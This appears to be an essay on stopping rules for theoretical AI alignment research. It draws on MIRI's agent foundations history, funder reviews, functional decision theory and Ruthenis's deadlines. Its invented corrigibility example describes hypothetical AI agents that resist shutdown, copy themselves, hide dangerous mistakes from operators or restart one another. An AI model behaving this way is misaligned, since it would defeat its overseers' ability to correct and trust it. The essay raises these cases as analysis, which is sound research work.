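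Both explanations predict poor reviews, so the reviews aren't evidence for one over the other. But if the problem was misunderstanding, further conversation should have changed some minds.

### One favourable reading

Lewis bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation of MIRI's research would not be more favourable. Lewis lost, and the money went to MIRI.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, after receiving a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction from a machine-learning researcher. The reviewer cared about AI safety and was generally regarded in the field as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's work. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but it now saw a much more robust case that the research had "a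 nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

The new grant came to $1.25 million a year, three-quarters of the way from the $500,000 Open Philanthropy gave in 2016 to the $1.5 million it had declined to give. The review was only one reason for the increase. Open Philanthropy had by then made several other grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. It also said that it wouldn't generally make such a grant based on one review, and that this review mattered because it already had other reasons to support MIRI.

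One enthusiastic reader should count for less if the funder has asked many. With the chances used above, a good review from a single reader raises belief in the agenda from 30% to 46%. If the funder instead asks ten independent readers and passes the agenda when at least one is enthusiastic, a sound agenda passes 89% of the time and an unsound one 65% of the time, so a pass raises belief only to 37%. Open Philanthropy's new reviewer, however, had read a different and better result than the outsiders of 2016 had.

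The grant also ran past 2018, when Open Philanthropy had planned its deeper reassessment. Open Philanthropy could have used a dated target that would have depended less on anyone's enthusiasm. In 2015 Soares had set MIRI the "very ambitious" benchmark of developing, by 2020, a full version of Hutter's ideal agent AIXI that is part of the world it reasons about. The grant ended in 2020, and the problem is still open.

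### Dewey's credences

Dewey had kept talking to MIRI, and in 2017 published a personal assessment of what MIRI called highly reliable agent design. This work aims to describe reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles, and it covers most of the agent foundations agenda. Dewey had no experiment to rely on, so the assessment shows how far a careful person can evaluate such work by argument alone.

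Dewey gave about a 20% chance that a mature version of this work would significantly help people build aligned AI if they had done little other alignment research. Dewey's main reason for doubt was finding no case where anyone had used a complete axiomatic description of reasoning to predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. AIXI and Solomonoff induction had been available for years and seemed never to have been used this way. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told Dewey that AIXI had inspired their work, but MIRI was hoping for a much stronger benefit than inspiration.

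Dewey then halved the figure to about 10%, because other research might make the theory unnecessary. Developers could train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to check with people when unsure. Such a system would not need to understand human values perfectly, since even a vague understanding is enough to know that the user doesn't want to be killed.

Soares replied that AIXI was a poor precedent because it mostly combined ideas the field already used, and that Bayes, Turing and Shannon were better examples of basic theory that engineers came to rely on. Soares also compared the danger to a decision made by the designers of the programming language C in the early 1970s. They marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length, which caused security holes for decades. The example shows that a small early choice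 can be hard to undo, but not that a general theory of computation would have warned anyone in time, which MIRI needs to show.

Despite a 10% credence, Dewey wanted MIRI to continue at about its current size, because if the research did turn out to matter, hardly anyone else would have paid for it. Dewey was ambivalent about funding MIRI's growth. This is consistent with the breakthrough model, in which the credence needed to justify funding depends on the cost and the prize. But Dewey was "frankly not sure" how many advocates among AI researchers it would take to change the assessment, and did not say how few would justify giving up.

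Dewey did say that a serious attempt to apply such a description to an existing AI system would be helpful evidence. Adding a deadline could have made that a kill criterion.

### Why argument settles so little

Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on its tests. Other work resembles ordinary science, where people have to interpret results but can run another experiment. Formal methods such as proof can also settle some questions. Conceptual work lacks these checks, and people disagree about it for much longer. Long disagreements also occur within science when the checks are weak, as when physicists debate theories that make no testable predictions.

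MIRI's papers raise some questions that readers can settle by checking a proof and others that no clarification can resolve. When an outside reviewer found gaps in the proof about delayed answers, Jessica Taylor, one of the paper's authors, posted clarifications, and Soares updated the paper. The reviewers and MIRI also disagreed about whether people can align powerful AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons. Soares traced most of the difference between MIRI's priorities and the advisers' to this question and to whether basic research can change which kind of AI comes first.

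The advisers mostly agreed that the work was unlikely to matter much, while MIRI disagreed. But the advisers talked to each other and belonged to the same small field, so a funder can't treat their opinions as four independent judgments. Christiano had thought about these topics for longest and was the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy suggested that a deeper understanding might explain his optimism, but his past collaboration with MIRI might also explain it.

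Carlsmith also distinguishes judging a piece of research from judging the process that produced it. If you can't follow a textbook on string theory, you can still ask whether competent physicists wrote it. Dewey relied partly on this kind of evidence. MIRI's researchers had been thoughtful about AI risk before almost anyone else, so Dewey thought it would be a mistake to give their view only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth. That is sensible, but a track record is a weak basis for deciding when to stop an agenda, because a good record from 2001 stays good however long the present agenda goes without results.

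### How philosophers received functional decision theory

Dewey considered a counterexample to the idea that expert indifference is a bad sign. MIRI's decision theory had won fewer supporters among professional philosophers than Dewey would have expected, even though a few philosophers who had examined it seriously thought well of it and Dewey was fairly sure it was a very significant step forward. Dewey attributed the lack of support to social dynamics and poor communication, but didn't extend that explanation to the rest of MIRI's work, because no comparable group of outsiders had vouched for it.

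The theory is now called functional decision theory, and its best-known application is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. You can take a closed box alone, or take both it and an open box that contains $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the $1 million is already there or it isn't, and the open box adds $1,000 either way. Functional decision theory recommends taking only the closed box. The predictor worked out what your decision process would choose, so the theory says to choose as if you were setting the result of that process wherever it is calculated, including in the predictor's head.

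Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares set out the theory in a 2017 paper. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed it for a journal and recommended major revisions, but the paper had already been through one round of review and the editors rejected it. Schwarz published his report in 2018, partly to explain why the theory was struggling to gain a hearing in philosophy. In 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most prestigious in the field, published a different paper defending the theory, by Ben Levinstein and Soares. A funder who judged the theory by journal acceptance would have reached opposite verdicts two years apart.

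Schwarz also thought functional decision theory was wrong. Suppose someone is blackmailing you, and paying would hurt you less than being exposed. The theory can tell you to refuse anyway, because people who are known to refuse don't get blackmailed. Schwarz replied that you are already being blackmailed, so you can't benefit from being someone who doesn't get blackmailed.

In 2019 William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, gave a more extreme case. You must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will kill you. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she predicted you would take the right-hand box. Functional decision theory recommends taking the box with the bomb. Its defenders reply that a rule should be judged across all the situations its followers might face. People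 who always take the left-hand box save $100 almost every time and meet the bomb once in a trillion trillion times. MacAskill thinks someone looking at the bomb has no reason to care about this average.

MacAskill also questioned whether the theory is well defined, since it depends on whether the predictor runs the same algorithm as you. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign where ours shows none, and no sign where ours shows a minus. Whether the two calculators compute the same function depends on what the foreign users mean by the sign, as well as on what happens inside the machines. This objection is more useful for judging the agenda than the examples of the blackmailer and the bomb, because theorists could answer it with a definition. Those examples mostly show that the two sides want different things from a theory of choice.

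### Experts can stay divided for decades

The PhilPapers survey asks academic philosophers for their views on standard questions. In 2009, forty years after Nozick's article on Newcomb's problem, 31% favoured taking both boxes and 21% favoured taking one. The rest gave some other answer, and many didn't know the problem well enough to have a view. In 2020 the figures were 39% and 31%. Among those who picked a side, support for one box rose from about 40% to 44%.

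Specialists did not agree either. In the 2009 survey, roughly six in ten decision theorists took both boxes and about a quarter took one. A criterion that required most specialists to agree would have ended research programmes that recommend taking one box, and nobody can tell whether that would have been a mistake without first solving the problem. Any theory that recommends one box, including MIRI's, also begins with most specialists against it, so a cool reception is weak evidence about the theory's particular merits.

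Philosophers' acceptance of functional decision theory also doesn't settle whether it will help anyone build safe AI. They might accept it as the best account of rational choice even if engineers find no use for it. They might also reject it because of the bomb thought experiment, even if engineers use it to work out how copies of an AI system will cooperate.

### A theorem that machine-learning researchers took up

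Some theory about agents has had a much easier reception. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that an agent that adapts well to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, a model of which things affect which others. The paper received an honourable mention in the awards of the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine learning conferences. Richens, Everitt and colleagues later proved the related theorem about agents with many goals.

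The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 30%. A tester replaces a growing share of ordinary days with days on which rain is impossible, and tells the agent what the share is. If the agent stops carrying the umbrella when half the days have been replaced, the chance of rain on an ordinary day must be 60%, since half of 60% is 30%. The tester can then force changes in other variables, such as cloud cover or air pressure, and use the same method to find which ones affect the rain. An agent that chooses correctly under every such change must already contain the information the tester recovers.

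Machine-learning researchers could adopt this theorem quickly because it was written for them. They were already debating whether AI systems need causal models, knew the mathematics from using it, and could think of agents to try the theorem on. Logical induction had none of these advantages. Its theorem may be just as deep, but a researcher who wanted to use it would have to learn an unfamiliar framework and would get an algorithm too slow to run.

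Adoption here measures how well a result fits the questions and tools people already have. A funder who wants usable results within a few years should care a great deal about that fit. Adoption is much weaker evidence of the value of an agenda meant to replace the existing tools.

### What adoption can measure instead

People also take up ideas for reasons unrelated to whether they are true or useful. *Agent Foundations Reminds Me of Continental Philosophy* (June 2026), by the LessWrong user IanWS, gives the example of Jacques Lacan, a French psychoanalyst who wrote about desire and the self in graphs and algebraic symbols. IanWS studied this tradition at college and remembers that working out the symbols was fun, like solving a hard puzzle, and that using them made one feel clever. When Lacan's major collection came out in 1966, other researchers had been building the modern science of the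 mind for nearly a decade, but Lacan and similar authors still attracted many imitators.

IanWS worries that some writing in agent foundations attracts people in the same way, by building theories on other theories without stating its assumptions. Readers pointed out that IanWS accuses the field of both too little rigour and too much formality. Others thought the post was unfair to researchers such as Christiano, Kosoy and Wentworth. IanWS conceded that the examples could be better, and explained that the target was hidden assumptions, not the field itself.

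The comparison with Lacan fits the field's essays better than its theorems, because Kosoy, unlike Lacan, writes down assumptions that critics can attack. But people can still join the field for the pleasure of the puzzle. One reader, who had lectured on agent foundations at a university in Tokyo, wrote that it would be a "great personal joy" to become one of the few people who understand the mathematics of infra-Bayesianism, and added that they could not see how it would help align AI.

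The lecturer ended the talk by asking whether any of this matters. If these theories apply to every agent, the lecturer argued, people should be able to ask whether ChatGPT uses functional decision theory, or whether Gemini updates its beliefs like an infra-Bayesian. The lecturer said that few had tried, and that the field had no good way to build on its own progress. That is a little too harsh, since theorists now build on logical induction and on Kosoy's early work. But it suggests that a result is better measured by how many people have used it to do something its authors did not do than by how many admire it.

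Counting admirers is hard because it isn't clear who is independent, and a citation count would treat them all as the same sort of evidence. In 2016 Lewis discounted the excitement about logical induction on mathematics blogs because the bloggers were former staff or already close to MIRI. Soares answered that Scott Aaronson had never worked with MIRI. Another blogger, Qiaochu Yuan, had been an unpaid intern there and had attended three of its early workshops. Yuan may have liked the theorem because it was good, or because of the same taste that led Yuan to the workshops.

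Shared training can also lead a whole community to repeat a claim, such as the one in the title of *We are confused about agency*. If a hundred people around MIRI repeat it, a funder learns little more than it would from the first few. The same applies to critics. Machine-learning researchers are trained to think that good work beats a benchmark, so if a hundred of them ignore a theory of ideal reasoning, that does not amount to a hundred independent refutations.

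### Neglected work has few adopters by definition

MIRI's supporters can reasonably object to judging it by its number of adopters, because it deliberately avoided problems that academics and companies were likely to work on, thinking it could add more elsewhere. Soares described its best results as "low-hanging fruit on strange branches". An organisation that chooses problems this way will have few adopters even if it chooses well, and a funder's money will make more difference because nobody else is paying. Open Philanthropy and Dewey both gave this as a reason to support MIRI despite their doubts.

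The argument is incomplete, because it could be used to defend any neglected idea equally well, and most neglected ideas deserve their neglect. A funder can learn more from adoption by counting only people who have studied the work closely. Suppose each such person has a 20% chance of taking up a sound agenda and a 5% chance of taking up an unsound one. If only five people have studied the agenda and none has taken it up, the probability that it is sound falls from 30% to 15%. If nobody has studied it, the probability stays at 30%, even if thousands of researchers have never heard of it.

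Rejections should be interpreted with the same care. In an example by IanWS, magazines accept 1% of short stories, and their editors can recognise the top tenth but choose at random within it. A writer who initially gives a story a 1% chance of being in the top hundredth should lower that to 0.91% after one rejection, 0.37% after ten and 0.13% after twenty. IanWS would stop submitting after about twenty. One journal's rejection of functional decision theory is similarly weak evidence against its value. Twenty rejections would be much stronger evidence, provided the editors didn't all share the same taste.

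A neglected agenda has few close readers, and most of them chose the work because they already liked it. The funder therefore has to pay sceptical outsiders to read it closely. Open Philanthropy did this, but most of its reviewers had time for only a paper or two. Dewey had 100 hours and many conversations, and ended at 10%. MIRI could reasonably object that a few hours with one paper were too few, but that objection is much harder to make about Dewey's 100 hours unless MIRI says how many would be enough.

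## Why have theoretical alignment programmes been stopped so far?

Open Philanthropy kept funding MIRI's theoretical work even though its advisers doubted it. The people who stopped such work were the ones who had started it. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky withdrew their support from one MIRI programme in 2020 and from another in 2024, both times partly because the work seemed too slow for the time left before advanced AI. MIRI had not published a kill criterion for either programme.

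### The projects MIRI gave up in 2020

In 2017 MIRI began new projects alongside agent foundations. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) describes the most ambitious one, which aimed to find a replacement for gradient descent, the method that trains almost all current AI systems through many small corrections. The resulting systems are hard to understand, and MIRI hoped for a method whose products people could understand from the start. Staff wrote programs to test their intuitions, many in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to logic. MIRI thought good engineers from many backgrounds could speed up this work, whereas agent foundations had needed a rare kind of mathematician.

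MIRI kept most of the work secret because it worried that insights into alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and because its researchers found that they thought more freely when nobody expected them to publish. It knew this would reduce feedback from outsiders and make it harder for donors to judge whether the work deserved support.

Soares wrote in 2018 that many at MIRI had "long-term models of what sorts of short-term feats indicate progress". A public list of those feats, with dates, could have served as a kill criterion. MIRI instead published a forecast that the research would not "die soon".

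A year later, in its fundraising post, MIRI (2019) quoted Soares as saying that progress had been slower than expected but steady. Soares felt less confused each week. For instance, the team would notice that three seemingly unrelated problems all needed order theory, the mathematics of relations such as "comes before". Soares expected exciting results on the core obstacles "reasonably soon", and MIRI planned to hire about ten more researchers by the end of 2021.

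In December 2020, MIRI published Soares's verdict that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work (MIRI, 2020). After three years of programming, Soares could not tell whether the team had carried out the idea badly, the domain was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. A programme can therefore include experiments and still end without anyone knowing why it failed. This matters because another team should try if the first one was at fault, but nobody should if the theory was wrong.

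Many of the staff, including Soares, kept some hope in the theory, and a few stayed to try to rescue the projects, while others left. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) summarises the reason for stopping as less concrete progress than MIRI had expected. A lack of money does not appear to have been the problem, since Open Philanthropy alone had given $4.38 million that year and MIRI skipped its winter fundraiser.

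Soares therefore felt steadily less confused in the year before giving up. The confusion may really have lifted, but the expected results did not follow. If Soares had written "by the end of 2020" instead of "reasonably soon", the work would have had a kill criterion that ended it at about the same time, and donors and recruits in 2019 would have known when to expect results.

During the pandemic, many MIRI researchers moved into shared houses in fairly rural places. MIRI thought this had led to shorter feedback cycles and more changes of direction, the biggest of which was the decision to stop. Staw found that outsiders stop failing projects more readily than the people who began them. Perhaps a change of surroundings helps a little in the same way, though one case is weak evidence.

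Work on agent foundations continued at MIRI after the decision. Scott Garrabrant published Cartesian frames that year, a way of describing agents that doesn't assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment, and Kosoy and Appel published infra-Bayesianism. Some readers took the announcement to mean that MIRI had abandoned its older agenda, and a staff member corrected them.

### The team MIRI let go in 2024

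MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan, and in 2023 it settled on persuading governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. Its strategy update ranked research below policy and communication, but did not announce the end of any team. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI wrote that it was "continuing to support various technical research programs".

Two months later, MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but had grown steadily more pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time, because AI was advancing so fast. Senior staff had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it a separate group that raised its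 own money while MIRI handled the administration, but in the end they preferred to part ways.

MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" and did not name a failed theorem or an overdue result. When readers pressed the point, a staff member replied that the leadership "didn't have enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The staff member personally thought it good on balance that the research existed. MIRI was therefore deciding about a team and a budget, and it never claimed to be judging the agenda. It did not seem short of money, since it had just over two years of reserves at the end of the year (MIRI, 2024).

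Abram Demski, who lost a job in the decision, describes it in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). Discussions about whether the team should exist took up much of Demski's research time in the first half of 2024. A kill criterion might have saved some of that time. Several people inside and outside MIRI then advised Demski to continue roughly the same research, and Demski did.

That research asks when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep its good properties, or more broadly when one intelligence can trust another. In 2018 Soares mentioned stumbling on a solution to the original version of this problem and said a paper would come out "soon. Or, at least, eventually". Six years later Demski still treated a broader version as the main problem to work on. Demski also thought secrecy had slowed research at MIRI by cutting off feedback, and had never understood what was meant to happen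 if somebody found something good enough. MIRI had apparently left its conditions for success vague, as it had its conditions for failure.

The work's defenders mostly objected to the reasoning behind the separation rather than the separation itself. One drafted an open letter against the decision, arguing that somebody should keep this research ready for when AI could help with it, but dropped the letter after talking to the team. It seemed healthier for the work to be in an organisation that believed in it.

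Another reader pointed out that MIRI wanted a long halt to AI development, which would give the team the years it was supposed to lack, and that the point of a halt is to use the extra time. The staff member answered that MIRI remained open to projects whose value depended on a halt, but had too little hope in this one. That reply is coherent, but it means the shortage of time can't have been the whole reason, and MIRI did not explain the rest.

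### What became of the research

Work on the agenda continued after it lost its best-known employer, MIRI. ALTER (2024), an Israeli non-profit, reported that its American sister project had hired Alex Appel and another researcher to work on Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda as MIRI turned away from mathematics. Work on natural abstractions had never depended on MIRI's team, and *The Plan* (2025) describes looking inside neural networks to learn how they represent patterns in the world. The field held a conference at Carnegie Mellon University in 2026, and newer groups such as Dovetail and AIXI Labs (founded in July 2026) work on related questions.

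The research has continued, but that is only weak evidence that it is sound, because researchers who have spent ten years on a question usually try to keep going. It does mean that 2024 does not count as a case of researchers exhausting an agenda.

The most recent case of someone concluding that a programme's central assumption was false comes from MIRI's first years. Its founders set out in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later examined this assumption and decided it was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. The old programme ended because everything in it rested on one premise and one of the people running it was willing to check that premise, not because an experiment had failed or a deadline had passed.

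Programmes also stop for reasons unrelated to their merits. In 2023 OpenAI gave its Superalignment team, which was not mainly a theoretical group, four years to solve the alignment problem. It disbanded the team the following year, after both leaders had left and before the deadline could be used to judge the work. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, complained that the team had struggled to get computing power.

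### Is a shortage of time a good reason to stop?

Soares argued in 2020 that alignment research has a deadline, so people whose work is too slow to meet it should switch to something with a real chance of doing so. Whether this is right depends on how the work makes progress.

In the breakthrough model, a deadline alone is no reason to stop early. Each year of work has the same chance of producing a breakthrough, and a breakthrough is worth the same whenever it arrives before the deadline. The deadline matters much more if success requires several steps in order, as Soares believed. In 2018 he wrote that researchers can't clear up some confusions until they have cleared up others.

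Suppose a sound agenda needs five results, one after another, and the researchers finish one every two years on average. Their chance of finishing all five is 56% in ten years, 11% in five and 2% in three. A researcher who learns that advanced AI will arrive sooner than expected can therefore have good reason to quit, even if nothing has gone wrong with the work.

The argument for stopping also depends on there being something better to do. Soares spoke of moving to projects with a real chance of success, but in December 2020 MIRI had not found any, and it remained just as pessimistic about everybody else's proposals. Stopping could still make sense as a way to free people to search for a better plan, though there was no guarantee that one existed. MIRI took about three years to choose one.

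Nobody knows when the deadline will come, either. In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when AI would match people in every area. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, and one researcher answered 52. A funder who planned only for the most likely date would ignore the cases where slow work has most of its value. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, recommends multiplying the probability of each scenario by how much a given strategy would achieve in it.

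Suppose there is a 70% chance that the five-step agenda has five years and a 30% chance that it has twenty. It succeeds 11% of the time in the first case and 97% in the second, or 37% overall. Nearly four-fifths of that 37% comes from the twenty-year case, though it is less likely. Lack of time is therefore a good reason to stop a slow agenda only for someone who is quite sure that the time is short.

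### Could later AI finish the work?

Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that a line of research can matter even if advanced AI arrives before people finish it. Nesov expected that AI systems would soon do alignment research themselves and that somebody would have to direct them. Even a hopelessly incomplete agenda could be part of their instructions. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Nesov thought this applied especially to agent foundations and decision theory, which had no prospect of practical use for decades by human effort alone.

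How much human work adds to the chance of finishing an agenda depends on how fast the AI is. The table shows the chance of finishing all five steps of the earlier agenda if five years are left and AI takes over the research for the last year.

| Speed of AI in the last year, compared with people | Nobody works on it before then | People work on it for the first four years |
|---|---|---|
| The same | under 0.1% | 11% |
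| Twice as fast | 0.4% | 18% |
| Ten times as fast | 56% | 83% |
| Twenty times as fast | 97% | 99% |

If AI is ten times as fast, four years of human work raise the chance of success by 27 percentage points. If it is twenty times as fast, those years hardly matter because the AI can do everything itself, so it may be better to wait. *You should delay engineering-heavy research* compares the choice to interstellar travel, where a probe launched in 2025 would probably reach Alpha Centauri later than one launched in 2040 with better engines. Nesov would answer that the early steps are different in kind, because people have to decide what the AI should work on, and they decide better if they already understand the subject.

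One of Nesov's readers, Nikola Jurkovic, pointed out that someone has to choose to put AI to work on the agenda. The leaders of the big AI companies won't do that if they don't respect the agenda, so its supporters should spend more effort on being credible. Wentworth disagreed, because companies sell access to models nearly as good as their best, and anyone can use these for their own research. But another reader, Lucas Teixeira, expected companies to keep most of their computing power for themselves once AI could do research. Thane Ruthenis, an independent researcher in agent foundations, thought they might stop selling their strongest models. If progress sped up enough, being ninety days behind could be like having GPT-2 when others had GPT-4.

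Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful, even allowing for Nesov's point. In the breakthrough model, with the earlier numbers, a tenfold cut in the value of a breakthrough, from 500 to 50, moves the stopping point from about thirty years to 5.4 years. Charbel-Raphaël also worried that a flawed agenda might steer later AI in the wrong direction, and suspected that researchers who had worked on theory for years would be a little too glad to accept the argument. Others doubted that people could trust the AI doing the research, in which case it would be a mistake to give it the hardest part of the problem.

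In 2026, AI solved hundreds of mathematical problems that people had left unfinished. This supports part of Nesov's case, as well as the concern behind MIRI's decisions that AI would advance much faster than the theory. But people had already stated those problems precisely, and Nesov's claim also covers agendas that are still confused, where Africa expected AI to need human judgement for longer.

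The handover looks much more promising for an agenda that has reached exact questions than for one that hasn't. One of Nesov's commenters similarly concluded that people should first work out how to check an approach and find evidence of whether it can work. People can use Nesov's argument, like a very low success rate, to excuse any number of years without results, whether or not the agenda is sound.

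### A deadline that Ruthenis set in advance

In December 2023 Ruthenis published dates, which MIRI had not done. Ruthenis was optimistic about solving alignment through agent foundations, with a "semi-arbitrary deadline" of 2030, and expected "intermediate solid results" by the end of 2025. The optimism came from the idea that an agent's thinking runs the world's processes backwards, from effects to causes when it perceives and from goals to actions when it plans. If that was right, the last big gap was a theory of abstraction. When a reader objected that 2030 was rather late, Ruthenis explained that it was the date for finishing the large engineering effort at the end, and that the theory should be ready sooner.

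Ruthenis returned to these dates in September 2025, three months before the first of them. In *Research Agenda* (2025), Ruthenis was "pretty satisfied" on the inside view, that is, judging by one's own understanding of the work rather than by how such projects usually go. But Ruthenis no longer thought researchers were on track to solve the whole alignment problem in time. The new aim was to build a powerful, human-readable model of the world with no agent attached, from which people might learn how to solve alignment or enhance human intelligence.

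The new plan has three subproblems. The first is how to learn a high-level concept, such as a cell, from low-level data, such as its molecules. Wentworth and Lorell's work on natural latents addresses this problem, and Ruthenis called the theory well developed. The second is how to recognise a known concept in unfamiliar data. Ruthenis understood this conceptually but had not formalised it. The third is how to sort raw data into sets from which a machine could learn concepts, and there were only preliminary ideas for doing this.

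Ruthenis had never said what would count as intermediate solid results, so whether this qualifies is open to judgement. One could argue that it does, because there was a clear plan and one subproblem was in good shape, or that it doesn't, because two of the three subproblems had no formal statement and the goal had changed. The new estimate was three to five years if things went well and under a decade otherwise, so the agenda would meet the 2030 deadline only on the optimistic estimate.

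Ruthenis was more open than most about how the agenda could fail. In the post, Ruthenis gave one possible reason to curtail it, that making such a model safe might prove harder than expected, and offered $5 to $100, from a pool of $500, to anyone who found a flaw that changed Ruthenis's mind. On the funding site Manifund, Ruthenis listed two main ways to fail: the core idea is wrong, or the research takes too long. If AI advanced quickly, Ruthenis expected to hand the mathematics to AI once the agenda was fully formal. Nesov makes the same argument without that condition. Ruthenis did not attach a date or a threshold to any of these warnings.

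Ruthenis's agenda was not stopped at the end of 2025. In March 2026, the newest full-length posts on Ruthenis's LessWrong page were still the overview and its four companion posts, all from one week the previous September, though this is weak evidence about what Ruthenis was doing in private. The funders' comments on Manifund's *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* don't mention the end-of-2025 date. Thomas Larsen had given $40,000 because he considered the agenda cheap, neglected and important if it worked, though he thought it would probably not end up mattering. In about September 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended another $50,000.

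## How could a stopping rule be written, and how would it fail?

Ruthenis set dates without saying what had to exist by then, and MIRI stopped two programmes without having published a condition for stopping them. A complete rule needs a state the research must reach, a deadline for reaching it and a consequence for missing it. Someone other than the researchers has to decide whether they have reached that state.

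### A rule for an invented agenda

The team and numbers in the example rule below are invented. Three researchers want to formally define corrigibility (an AI's acceptance of correction) in a way that engineers could apply to a trained agent. They agree on the rule with their funder before starting work on 1 January 2027.

1. The team must solve three subproblems. By 30 June 2028 it needs a definition that correctly sorts at least 18 of 20 examples it has never seen. By 31 December 2029 it needs a proof, in a form that a proof assistant accepts, that an agent meeting the definition has no incentive to cause or prevent its own shutdown, and that the same is true of any successor it builds. By 30 June 2031 it must predict which of ten trained agents will resist correction, and get at least nine right.
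2. Missing any of these dates ends the grant.
3. The team expects a sound agenda to solve about one subproblem a year, and an unsound one to solve one every five years.
4. The definition has to let operators stop the agent, leave the agent able to do useful work, and still hold after the agent changes itself. A proof that no definition can do all of this ends the grant at once. The team would also like a computer to be able to apply the definition, but would settle for a slower check by people, so a proof that rules out only the computer check ends nothing.
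5. Three paid judges decide whether the team has met each condition. The team picks one, the funder picks a sceptic, and those two pick the third. Before work starts they write 40 examples, give the team 20 and lock the rest away. One might be an agent that leaves its off switch alone but first copies itself to another computer. The judges can't move a date.
6. The team may change its question once. It must then solve all three subproblems for the new question by the original final date.
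7. When the grant ends, each researcher gets six months' pay. The team publishes its notes, including the definitions that failed and the examples that defeated them. The funder announces that it has ended a grant, not that the agenda is unsound, and anyone who can handle one of those examples may apply to start again.

If the team is right about the rates, and its chance of solving the next subproblem stays constant over time, a sound agenda meets all three dates 66% of the time and an unsound one 4% of the time, so the rule wrongly kills 34% of sound agendas. Most of these false kills come at the first date, which 22% of sound agendas miss. Missing it lowers the estimated chance that the agenda is sound from 30% to 11%. If unsound agendas solved the first subproblem half as fast as sound ones, a miss would still lower the estimate to 17%.

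### Three histories

Suppose first that the agenda is sound but slow, and needs two years for each subproblem instead of one. In June 2028 its definition gets only 15 of the 20 hidden examples right, because it mishandles agents that talk their operators out of pressing the switch. The agenda therefore misses the first date, and the grant ends. If the researchers had carried on, they would have repaired the definition in 2029 and finished in 2033, so this is a false kill. This outcome is likely, since 73% of sound agendas this slow would miss at least one of the dates.

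In the second history, the agenda is unsound but very productive. Under its definition, an agent is corrigible if operators are as likely to press the off switch as they would be if the agent did nothing. The definition correctly classifies 19 of the hidden examples. By the end of 2029 the team has proved thirty theorems, including the one it needed, and the judges find nothing wrong with any of them.

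But an agent might discover that it has made a dangerous mistake and keep quiet. An agent that did nothing would have kept quiet too, so the operators are equally unlikely to press the switch in both cases, and the definition counts the silent agent as corrigible. The judges missed this because in all 40 of their examples the operators could see what the agent had done.

The rule rightly ignores the other twenty-nine theorems, but it still lets the agenda through at the first two dates. The grant ends in June 2031 on the third subproblem, because four of the ten trained agents hide their mistakes and the team had predicted that all four would accept correction. If three of the hidden examples had involved concealment, the funder would have paid for three fewer years. If none of the ten agents had had anything to hide, the team would have passed the last test too, and the rule would never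 have stopped an agenda that should have been stopped.

In the third history, the team meets the first deadline and then changes its question. In February 2029, the researchers notice that a group of agents can resist correction even if every member accepts it, because each agent lets the operators stop it but the others start it again. The team decides to study groups of agents instead. Under the sixth clause, it has 28 months to solve three new subproblems. If the new question is sound and the team still solves an average of one subproblem a year, it has a 41% chance of finishing in time, so the clause will probably produce a false kill.

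A more lenient clause would reset the deadline whenever the team changed its research question, but a team could then postpone the deadline forever by changing its question before each one. The judges would have to decide whether the team had changed its question because of something it learned or to avoid being stopped, and the two can look the same from outside.

### When only the researcher can see progress

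The judges in this illustration can test each result, but often a funder can only ask the researcher how the work is going. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) works out how the funder should use the answer. In its model, a project needs two breakthroughs in sequence. Only the researcher sees the first, while everyone can see the second. The researcher can also secretly spend the money on something else, which benefits the researcher but doesn't advance the project.

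If the funder could see the first breakthrough, it would set a firm deadline for each of the two breakthroughs. Because it can't, a researcher facing a firm first deadline with nothing to show would falsely claim success and divert the money until it ran out. A single deadline for the whole project also fails. Near the end, halving the time left halves what a researcher can gain by diverting money, but it cuts the chance of making both breakthroughs to about a quarter of what it was. A researcher who still needs both will therefore give up at some point and divert the remaining money.

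The best contract guarantees funding up to a soft deadline, when the researcher must report on their progress. If they report the first breakthrough, they get a short, firm deadline for the second. If they report nothing, they go on probation, during which the funder may end the project at random at any time. A researcher who makes the first breakthrough during probation reports it and gets the same short deadline.

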